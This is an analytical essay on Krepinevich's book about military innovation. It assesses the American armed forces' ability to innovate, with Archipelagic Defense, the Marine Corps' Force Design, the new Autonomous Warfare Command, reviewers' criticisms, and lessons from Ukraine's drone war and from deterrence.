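Krepinevich concludes that the American armed forces "exhibit few, if any" of the traits (p. 443 of the print edition, quoted by Rocky Mountain Navy). He blames institutions much more than technology. For a decade after the Cold War, the United States had no major power to plan against, and then it was busy fighting terrorists and insurgents. Its senior officers change jobs too often. It buys weapons slowly, and the services rarely rehearse together for a specific war with a major power. Krepinevich quotes General John Hyten, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that "the entire process is broken."

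Krepinevich's most detailed complaint is about how the United States develops new ways of fighting, and *Archipelagic Defense 2.0* (Krepinevich, 2023), a Hudson Institute study, reviews the record. In 1999 the Pentagon set up Joint Forces Command as the only major command responsible for this work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the command had to concentrate on terrorism and insurgency, and the Pentagon closed it in 2011. The job passed to the Joint Staff, which works by consensus among the services.

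Krepinevich's own think tank had proposed AirSea Battle, a concept for using air and naval forces against China in the Western Pacific. The Pentagon opened an Air-Sea Battle Office but broadened the concept to cover almost any conflict short of nuclear war, in any region, and in 2015 the Joint Staff folded it into another concept. In 2018 Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered concepts for China and Russia. Two years later the chairman of the Joint Chiefs divided a new Joint Warfighting Concept among the services. The Army took logistics, the Navy long-range fires and the Air Force the command network, but no service volunteered to take information. The parts were hard to combine because they rested on different assumptions. Admiral Philip Davidson, who led American forces in the Pacific, proposed a concept for his own region and a network of ranges to test it on, but he retired soon afterwards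 and the idea lapsed. His case illustrates Krepinevich's complaints about vague joint concepts, short tenures and weak experiments.

Krepinevich argues that without a concept, the Pentagon runs on "program momentum". It is, in a passage Huminski quotes, "continuing to field capabilities that are moving through the production pipeline". Each purchase may be defensible on its own, but the resulting force reflects the problems of ten or twenty years ago.

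Krepinevich has a stake in this judgment. He advised Joint Forces Command for seven years and sat on the commission that criticised the Pentagon's planning in 2018, and some of the ideas that the Pentagon diluted were his. Some American war planning is also secret, so outsiders may underrate it. Others have reached similar conclusions, though. Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, quoted by the Atlantic Council, wrote in September 2023 that the services still develop major concepts "largely in isolation" and have no shared understanding of how they would fight together. Krepinevich's verdict is more convincing about the joint force than about every service. "Few, if any" seems too strong because, by his own account, the Air Force built the Red Flag exercise, which it still runs.

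### Archipelagic Defense as a worked example

Krepinevich sets four operational challenges for the United States. The fourth, which Todd finds the most compelling, is to use non-nuclear means to deter, and if necessary defeat, attempts to cut the routes that link the country to its overseas theatres and trading partners. This is rather loose by Krepinevich's own standard, since it specifies neither an enemy nor a region. A navy would prepare differently for Chinese submarines in the Pacific than for Russian ones in the Atlantic.

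Archipelagic Defense, the concept Krepinevich has developed since leading a Pentagon summer study in 2014, is much more specific. The opponent is China, and the area to defend is the First Island Chain, above all Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. Under Chinese doctrine, a major offensive requires control of the air, the sea and the flow of information, so the allies can stop an offensive by denying China that control, without winning it themselves.

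Krepinevich (2018) argues in *How To Implement The National Defense Strategy In Pacific* that forces must be in place before a war starts, because reinforcements would have to cross waters within easy range of Chinese missiles. Ground troops would dig in on the islands with anti-ship missiles, air defences, mines and jamming equipment. Ships and aircraft would then not have to guard every island and could move to wherever China masses its forces. Bombers, submarines with cruise missiles and cyber forces would form a further reserve that can act from a distance. He expects the change to be hardest for the ground forces, which would have to sink ships and shoot down aircraft.

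The Pentagon can use a plan like this to decide what to buy and what to test in exercises. It favours missile launchers, mines and hardened shelters over more large warships. Krepinevich's model for such a plan is AirLand Battle, the Cold War concept for striking the rear waves of a Soviet attack on Western Europe while NATO's front line held off the first. The Army bought long-range missiles and Apache helicopters to carry it out.

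Archipelagic Defense remains a proposal, and Krepinevich says military planners should test it and discard it if it fails. According to his 2023 study, the US Army and Marine Corps have adopted some elements, and Japan's ground forces have perhaps gone furthest. The concept is also specific enough to debate. Todd, a lawyer for the Air Force command that runs the bombers, criticises the Air Force's reliance on forward bases and short-range fighters and would rely more on long-range weapons that can operate from safer places. A war game could compare the two approaches.

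### Force Design and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Huminski cites the US Marine Corps as an exception to this bleak assessment. Under Force Design 2030, which General David Berger launched as commandant, the Corps gave up all its tanks and much of its artillery to pay for missiles, drones and small units that can operate from islands within range of Chinese weapons. The role of these units is close to the one that Archipelagic Defense assigns to ground forces.

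The Marines score well on vision and operational challenge because Berger named the opponent and the kind of war. They also changed how they measured their strength, from weight of armour and artillery to range and the ability to stay hidden. Berger served only four years, but his successor, Eric Smith, kept the plan. The Corps is weakest on hedging because it gave up its tanks before many of the new missiles had arrived, which is partly why retired Marine generals attacked the plan. Huminski regrets that the service that did the most to adapt also drew the fiercest criticism. However, the Marines are only one small service and would depend on the Navy to move and supply them. Force Design disproves "few, if any" for the Corps, but it does not supply the joint concept that Krepinevich says is missing.

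The Autonomous Warfare Command is a much newer and larger project. In July 2026 the Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put several drone efforts under one manager. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the new command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from all the services. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

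*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets the timetable for the command. The planners were to give the services directions on robotics career fields by 4 December and consult Congress on the command's legal powers by the end of the month. They plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October. A new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

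The command does best on measures of effectiveness. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone cost. This is a real change for a military that has long preferred a few excellent, expensive weapons. The command also has a vision of sorts, which is to field large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. But its mission statement doesn't specify an enemy, place or military problem, and is organised around a type of equipment. Krepinevich makes the same complaint about the joint concepts.

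It is too early to judge the exercises, although DefenseScoop reported that Hegseth had ordered the services in an earlier directive to form experimental drone units and use more drones in training. Cheap drones could make hedging easier, since a military can buy several types and replace them quickly, but rushing into mass production could leave it with large stocks of the wrong model.

In a speech quoted by Weeks (2026) in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*, Hegseth promised "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history". A year is very fast for setting up a new headquarters. But Krepinevich's decade or two is the time a force needs to learn to fight differently, and a headquarters can open long before then. Joint Forces Command also began as the one headquarters in charge of changing how Americans fight, and within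 about two years it had another job.

So far the project seems to fit Posen's account better than Rosen's. A civilian secretary is driving it, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar* describes an earlier push in Congress for a robotics command. Yet the instruction on career fields is what Rosen would look for. That instruction will matter if drone specialists can become generals and admirals, which the services will not know until many years after the command opens.

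## How was the book received, and do the criticisms hold?

Most reviewers, many of them from the institutions Krepinevich was criticising, liked the book and accepted his bleak verdict on the American armed forces. Admiral Stavridis, who once commanded NATO's forces, called it "a brilliant book" in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine, and read it as a challenge to his own service's leaders. Todd, the Air Force lawyer, could think of no other recent work that had better equipped him to consider the country's military problems. Zachery Tyson Brown, an analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, wrote in a review for the US Army War College Press that the book raised questions for policymakers, such as whether new technologies can fit into existing military structures or need new ones. Huminski, who directs a national security centre in Washington, thought the thesis sound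 and guessed that Krepinevich would grade the Pentagon no higher than a D. Congressman Mike Gallagher, in an endorsement, called the book "an essential read for those entrusted with keeping our nation safe".

Reviewers further from the Pentagon were also favourable but had more objections. Overy called Krepinevich "a sure and scrupulous guide" to what readers should feel pessimistic about, but doubted that the new weapons would work as planned. Reviewers in two Pakistani strategic-studies journals recommended the book. Iraj Abid, in *CISS Insight*, wanted more on how China and Russia see the competition, and Shah Muhammad, in the *Journal of Aerospace & Security Studies*, thought the survey of new technology had gaps. Overy is the only academic historian in this group, and he covered the whole book in a single essay. The Fisher chapter, in which Krepinevich takes a side in a long dispute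 among naval historians, therefore got little specialist scrutiny.

Some military schools teach the book. HonestMOS's *Core Curriculum Reading*, which reproduces an official list, includes it among twelve books for majors attending the Army's Command and General Staff College. The Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies ends its curriculum with a course on technology and innovation. Study notes for the course suggest that students read Krepinevich in the tenth seminar and Stephen Biddle's *Military Power*, which argues nearly the opposite, in the eleventh. The Marine Corps War College left the book off its 2025 reading list, although Huminski thinks the Marines follow the book's advice better than any other service.

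### Does Krepinevich overrate technology?

According to a short notice in *Foreign Affairs*, Krepinevich's approach risks overstating the importance of technology. Muhammad praises Krepinevich for avoiding that mistake by treating technologies as enablers and emphasizing vision, tenure, concepts and exercises.

The book's argument mostly supports Muhammad. Krepinevich points out that all four of his successful militaries worked with technologies their rivals could also see, but differed from those rivals in how they combined and tested those technologies. He is also careful about AI, and warns that an enemy could corrupt the data it depends on.

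The warning applies more strongly to Krepinevich's second chapter, on the long-run trend towards speed, range and precision. He explains the trend partly by the newer places to fight (under the sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace), where those qualities are an advantage. Organisation plays little part in this argument. If the trend were a law, a military could buy fast, long-range weapons and expect to gain an advantage. Krepinevich treats it as a tendency with at least one large exception, nuclear weapons, but Huminski thinks it still leads him to dismiss the tank too early.

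Huminski worries more about the book's readers. He thinks American defence policy suffers from "technological fetishism", because buying a missile is much easier than reforming an institution, and he fears that policymakers will treat the book as a list of technologies to buy. Stavridis's review suggests that Huminski has a point, since it summarises the thesis as a call for militaries to "pursue disruptive technologies", whereas Krepinevich advises starting from the military problem.

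Muhammad's complaint that the technology chapter never mentions robotics is too strong. The chapter covers autonomy, drone swarms and drone attacks on Russian and Saudi sites, and Muhammad's own review discusses the swarms. It would be fairer to say that Krepinevich neglects ground robots, such as those the US Army has been testing since 2020 in its Project Convergence exercises.

### The history and the forecast

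Huminski considers the historical analysis "by far the strongest" part of the book and the survey of new technology merely adequate. Overy thinks Krepinevich tells the historical cases well enough, but that they offer limited help in understanding precision warfare. He thinks Part I matters more to the general reader.

Huminski is right about the evidence. A historian can check what American officers learned from the *Langley*, but nobody can yet check a forecast about quantum computing. Overy doubts the relevance of the historical cases, and his argument is strongest on how long a pioneer's lead will last. Fisher relied on shipyards that no rival could match, and the United States kept the F-117 secret for years. Today, private companies develop much of the important technology and sell it around the world. ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, an interview with the military analyst Rob Lee,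 covers the role of Chinese components and commercial drones at the front. A force that finds a clever use for such products may keep its lead for only a few months, and none of the book's four cases resembles that.

The history is more useful as a guide to institutions, since short tours and staged exercises hamper learning about drones as much as they hampered learning about biplanes. Overy uses history similarly. He compares America's problem of facing several rivals at once with the one Britain and France faced in the 1930s. They eventually handled it by identifying Germany as the greatest threat, which is close to Krepinevich's own advice to define the operational challenge.

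### Ukraine

Abid and Muhammad both fault the book, published in 2023, for ignoring the war in Ukraine. If Rocky Mountain Navy is right that Krepinevich submitted the text in late 2021, he finished it before the invasion. A university press needs many months to edit and index a book with over a hundred pages of notes and other end matter. A chapter added in mid-2022 would also have missed most of the drone war that followed. He could perhaps have added a short preface, but the omission does not weaken his argument.

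In December 2024, Overy tested that argument against the war. Russia had fielded drones, hypersonic missiles and modern aircraft, yet the fighting soon became a war of attrition between infantry, artillery and tanks. He saw something similar in Gaza, where Israel's precise weapons had brought neither a quick victory nor much protection for civilians. Krepinevich stresses speed and surprise, and Overy found neither in these wars. He thinks friction, Clausewitz's term for the accidents and errors that make everything in war harder than planned, is as strong as it was in the nineteenth century.

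Some of these criticisms are less damaging than they look. Precision weapons let an army hit what it aims at, however many buildings it chooses to target. Krepinevich also does not promise short wars once both sides have the new weapons. In his third chapter he expects opposing strike complexes to create a no-man's-land hundreds or thousands of miles deep. An attacker might cross it by winning the scouting contest, exhausting the enemy's weapons, widening the war to other regions or plain attrition. A deadlock between two armies that can see and hit each other fits his picture of a mature regime.

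The opening weeks of the war in Ukraine are harder for Krepinevich to explain. He had counted Russia among the powers that had caught up in precision warfare, and in February 2022 it had far more long-range missiles than Ukraine, which his theory suggests should have been a great advantage. One possible explanation is that Russia had bought the components of a precision strike system without learning to use them together, since its forces were often slow to strike targets after finding them. This fits his view of technology, but it also means that he overrated Russia in peacetime, and an analyst could make the same mistake about China.

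More evidence on drones has appeared since Overy wrote. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), Justin Bronk put their share of casualties at up to 70 percent on some parts of the front, and ChinaTalk puts it at 80 percent for the war as a whole. According to Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon thinks that mass-produced drones have replaced artillery in the close fight and that hardly anything can move unobserved along the static 600-mile front.

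War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, published a much lower figure. First-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target by video, reportedly destroy only 10 to 15 percent of vehicles, and most of their strikes hit vehicles already stopped by a mine or an anti-tank missile. Both sets of figures can be right because most casualties are soldiers, not vehicles.

None of these percentages measures the large rise in effectiveness that Krepinevich's definition requires. Drones could cause 80 percent of casualties simply by replacing scarce artillery shells. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) nevertheless argues, in *How Ukraine is driving doctrinal change in modern warfare*, that the changes together amount to a revolution in military affairs, and also cites the trouble Iran's drones have recently given American and Gulf forces. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones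 on the Battlefield*, sees a tactical revolution but doubts its strategic effect because countermeasures are developing so fast. Some of that doubt now looks dated. In July 2026 the retired general David Petraeus credited Ukraine with "persistent strategic pressure on a much larger adversary" through attacks on air defences, fuel depots and supply lines as well as the front (quoted in Minot Daily News, 2026).

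Biddle's theory predicts less change. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that the last great innovation in land warfare was the "modern system", which armies had worked out by 1918 to survive machine guns and artillery. Attackers spread out, use cover and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy under cover. Defenders dig in, arrange their positions in depth and hold back reserves. In his view, later weapons have mostly made it more dangerous to do this badly. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), he similarly argued that American weapons were so devastating in the Gulf War because Iraqi units had prepared poor positions and failed to post lookouts. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites his list of inventions whose effects military thinkers overestimated, including dynamite, the machine gun and the atom bomb.

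Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, raise the possibility, which Biddle would recognise, that drones may look dominant because the armies facing them manoeuvre poorly. Much of what soldiers in Ukraine do fits the modern system. They dig deeper, spread out further and advance in twos and threes. But the system depends on concealment. If drones can watch every field, an army can keep soldiers alive by spreading them out but cannot gather enough of them to break through. The best test would be an attack on a front like this by a well-trained army that controlled the air. Ukraine's stalled 2023 offensive did not provide that test because many of its brigades were new and it had little air cover.

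So far the war supports Krepinevich on scouting and precision, but not on speed. Quadcopters are far slower than artillery shells, but they are effective because they are accurate, cheap and available in huge numbers. The war also counts against his emphasis on peacetime, since both armies learned most of what they know about small drones while fighting. Its lessons for the Western Pacific are limited. Defense.info cautions that close combat is only part of the fight, and the small quadcopters that dominate a trench line could not cross the Taiwan Strait.

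### Deterrence

Abid disagrees with Krepinevich most directly on deterrence, arguing that it remains robust between nuclear-armed states. India and Pakistan have avoided full-scale war, as have the United States and its two main rivals, and fear of nuclear weapons has kept the fighting in Ukraine from spreading.

This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because Krepinevich claims that deterrence is getting harder, not that it has collapsed. Even if the annual chance of a war between major powers had doubled from 0.5 to 1 percent, a decade without one would still be likely, because its probability would fall only from about 95 to about 90 percent.

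Two events in 2025 give each side some support. In May, India and Pakistan fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones, and then stopped. In June, Ukraine used cheap drones to damage bombers that belong to Russia's nuclear forces. As Abid would expect, Russia did not reply with nuclear weapons. But a country with no nuclear weapons had attacked part of a nuclear arsenal with conventional ones, an example of the blurring between conventional and nuclear war that worries Krepinevich.

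The disagreement shrinks if nuclear war is considered separately from conventional war. Fear of nuclear war may prevent it without preventing conventional war, an idea that Cold War strategists called the stability-instability paradox. Krepinevich's *The Big One* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* essay published nine months after the book, fits this idea because it describes a long conventional war between China and an American-led coalition as "perhaps likely". Such a war could stay conventional only if nuclear deterrence held on both sides throughout. So Abid may be right about nuclear weapons, and Krepinevich may also be right that a major war is becoming harder to prevent.

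Overy is closer to Krepinevich on deterrence. He notes that British and French threats did not stop Hitler in 1939, and that Japan responded to American sanctions in 1941 by attacking. He also suggests that China may be building its missile forces to deter the United States and Japan. These are large questions, and Huminski calls the deterrence chapter "far too short". The page counts support his criticism, since deterrence gets 19 pages and the new technologies get 56.

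### Numbers and novelty

Overy cites Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) to support his point that new weapons must also arrive in large numbers, but Ding's book is mainly about economic growth. Ding argues that some leading economies overtake others because they spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, through many industries. This depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers than on making the first breakthrough. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and mass production more widely and became the leading economy. Japan led in several electronics industries in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which was better at spreading computing through the rest of its economy.

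Ding's book therefore does not show that having many weapons beats having new ones. It does undercut Krepinevich's subtitle, *How Disruptive Military Innovation Determines the Fates of Great Powers*. If a great power's position depends mainly on how its economy develops over decades, a military innovation can win a campaign without settling the country's fate. In Krepinevich's German case, the army that had changed most by 1940 belonged to a state that was in ruins five years later. The New York Journal of Books praises him for avoiding sweeping conclusions. He does avoid them in his chapter on the traits of innovators, but "determines" is sweeping, and the phrase he uses in the text, a "potentially decisive advantage", is much easier to defend.

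Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the same idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). They argue that electricity changed militaries in many ways over a long period, and they expect AI to do the same. On that view, being first with one AI weapon would matter less than being able to use AI well throughout a force.

Overy's point about numbers has better support in work on drones. Davis (2025) argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that cheap drones have created "precision mass", and he bases part of his case on two older models of combat, one of which is Lanchester's square law. When every unit can aim at any enemy unit, a force's strength equals the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. If a military revolution made each unit ten times as effective, an opponent with ordinary units could match it with about 3.2 times as many, because 3.2 squared is roughly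 ten. The law fits drones hunting over open ground better than infantry in trenches, who can rarely all see one another.

The other model, the naval officer Wayne Hughes's salvo equations, treats an attack as a single volley and subtracts the shots the defender can stop. Against a ship that can intercept 15 drones, a volley of 20 scores 5 hits and a volley of 40 scores 25. Doubling the volley multiplies the hits by five, so cheap weapons in large numbers can overwhelm an excellent defence. Michael Horowitz makes the general point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Autonomous Ukraine* that "mass is back".

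Novelty still matters. Krepinevich's pioneers have their advantage early, and numbers should count for more as a regime matures. He says precision warfare has now matured, so production ought to be a central concern for the United States. *The Next National Defense Strategy* cites war games over Taiwan in which the United States would probably run out of critical precision munitions in less than a week.

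Krepinevich published a study of long wars, *Protracted Great-Power War*, in 2020, before most of his reviewers raised the subject. In *The Big One*, he wrote that a long war with China would probably be "the decisive military test" for the United States and its partners. That view is hard to reconcile with the book's emphasis on being first. In a war that lasts for years, both sides have time to copy each other's methods, and each has to replace the weapons it fires in the opening weeks. Yet in the book's list of peacetime traits, Krepinevich deals with production mainly as a matter of speed and says much less about how long a country could sustain it.
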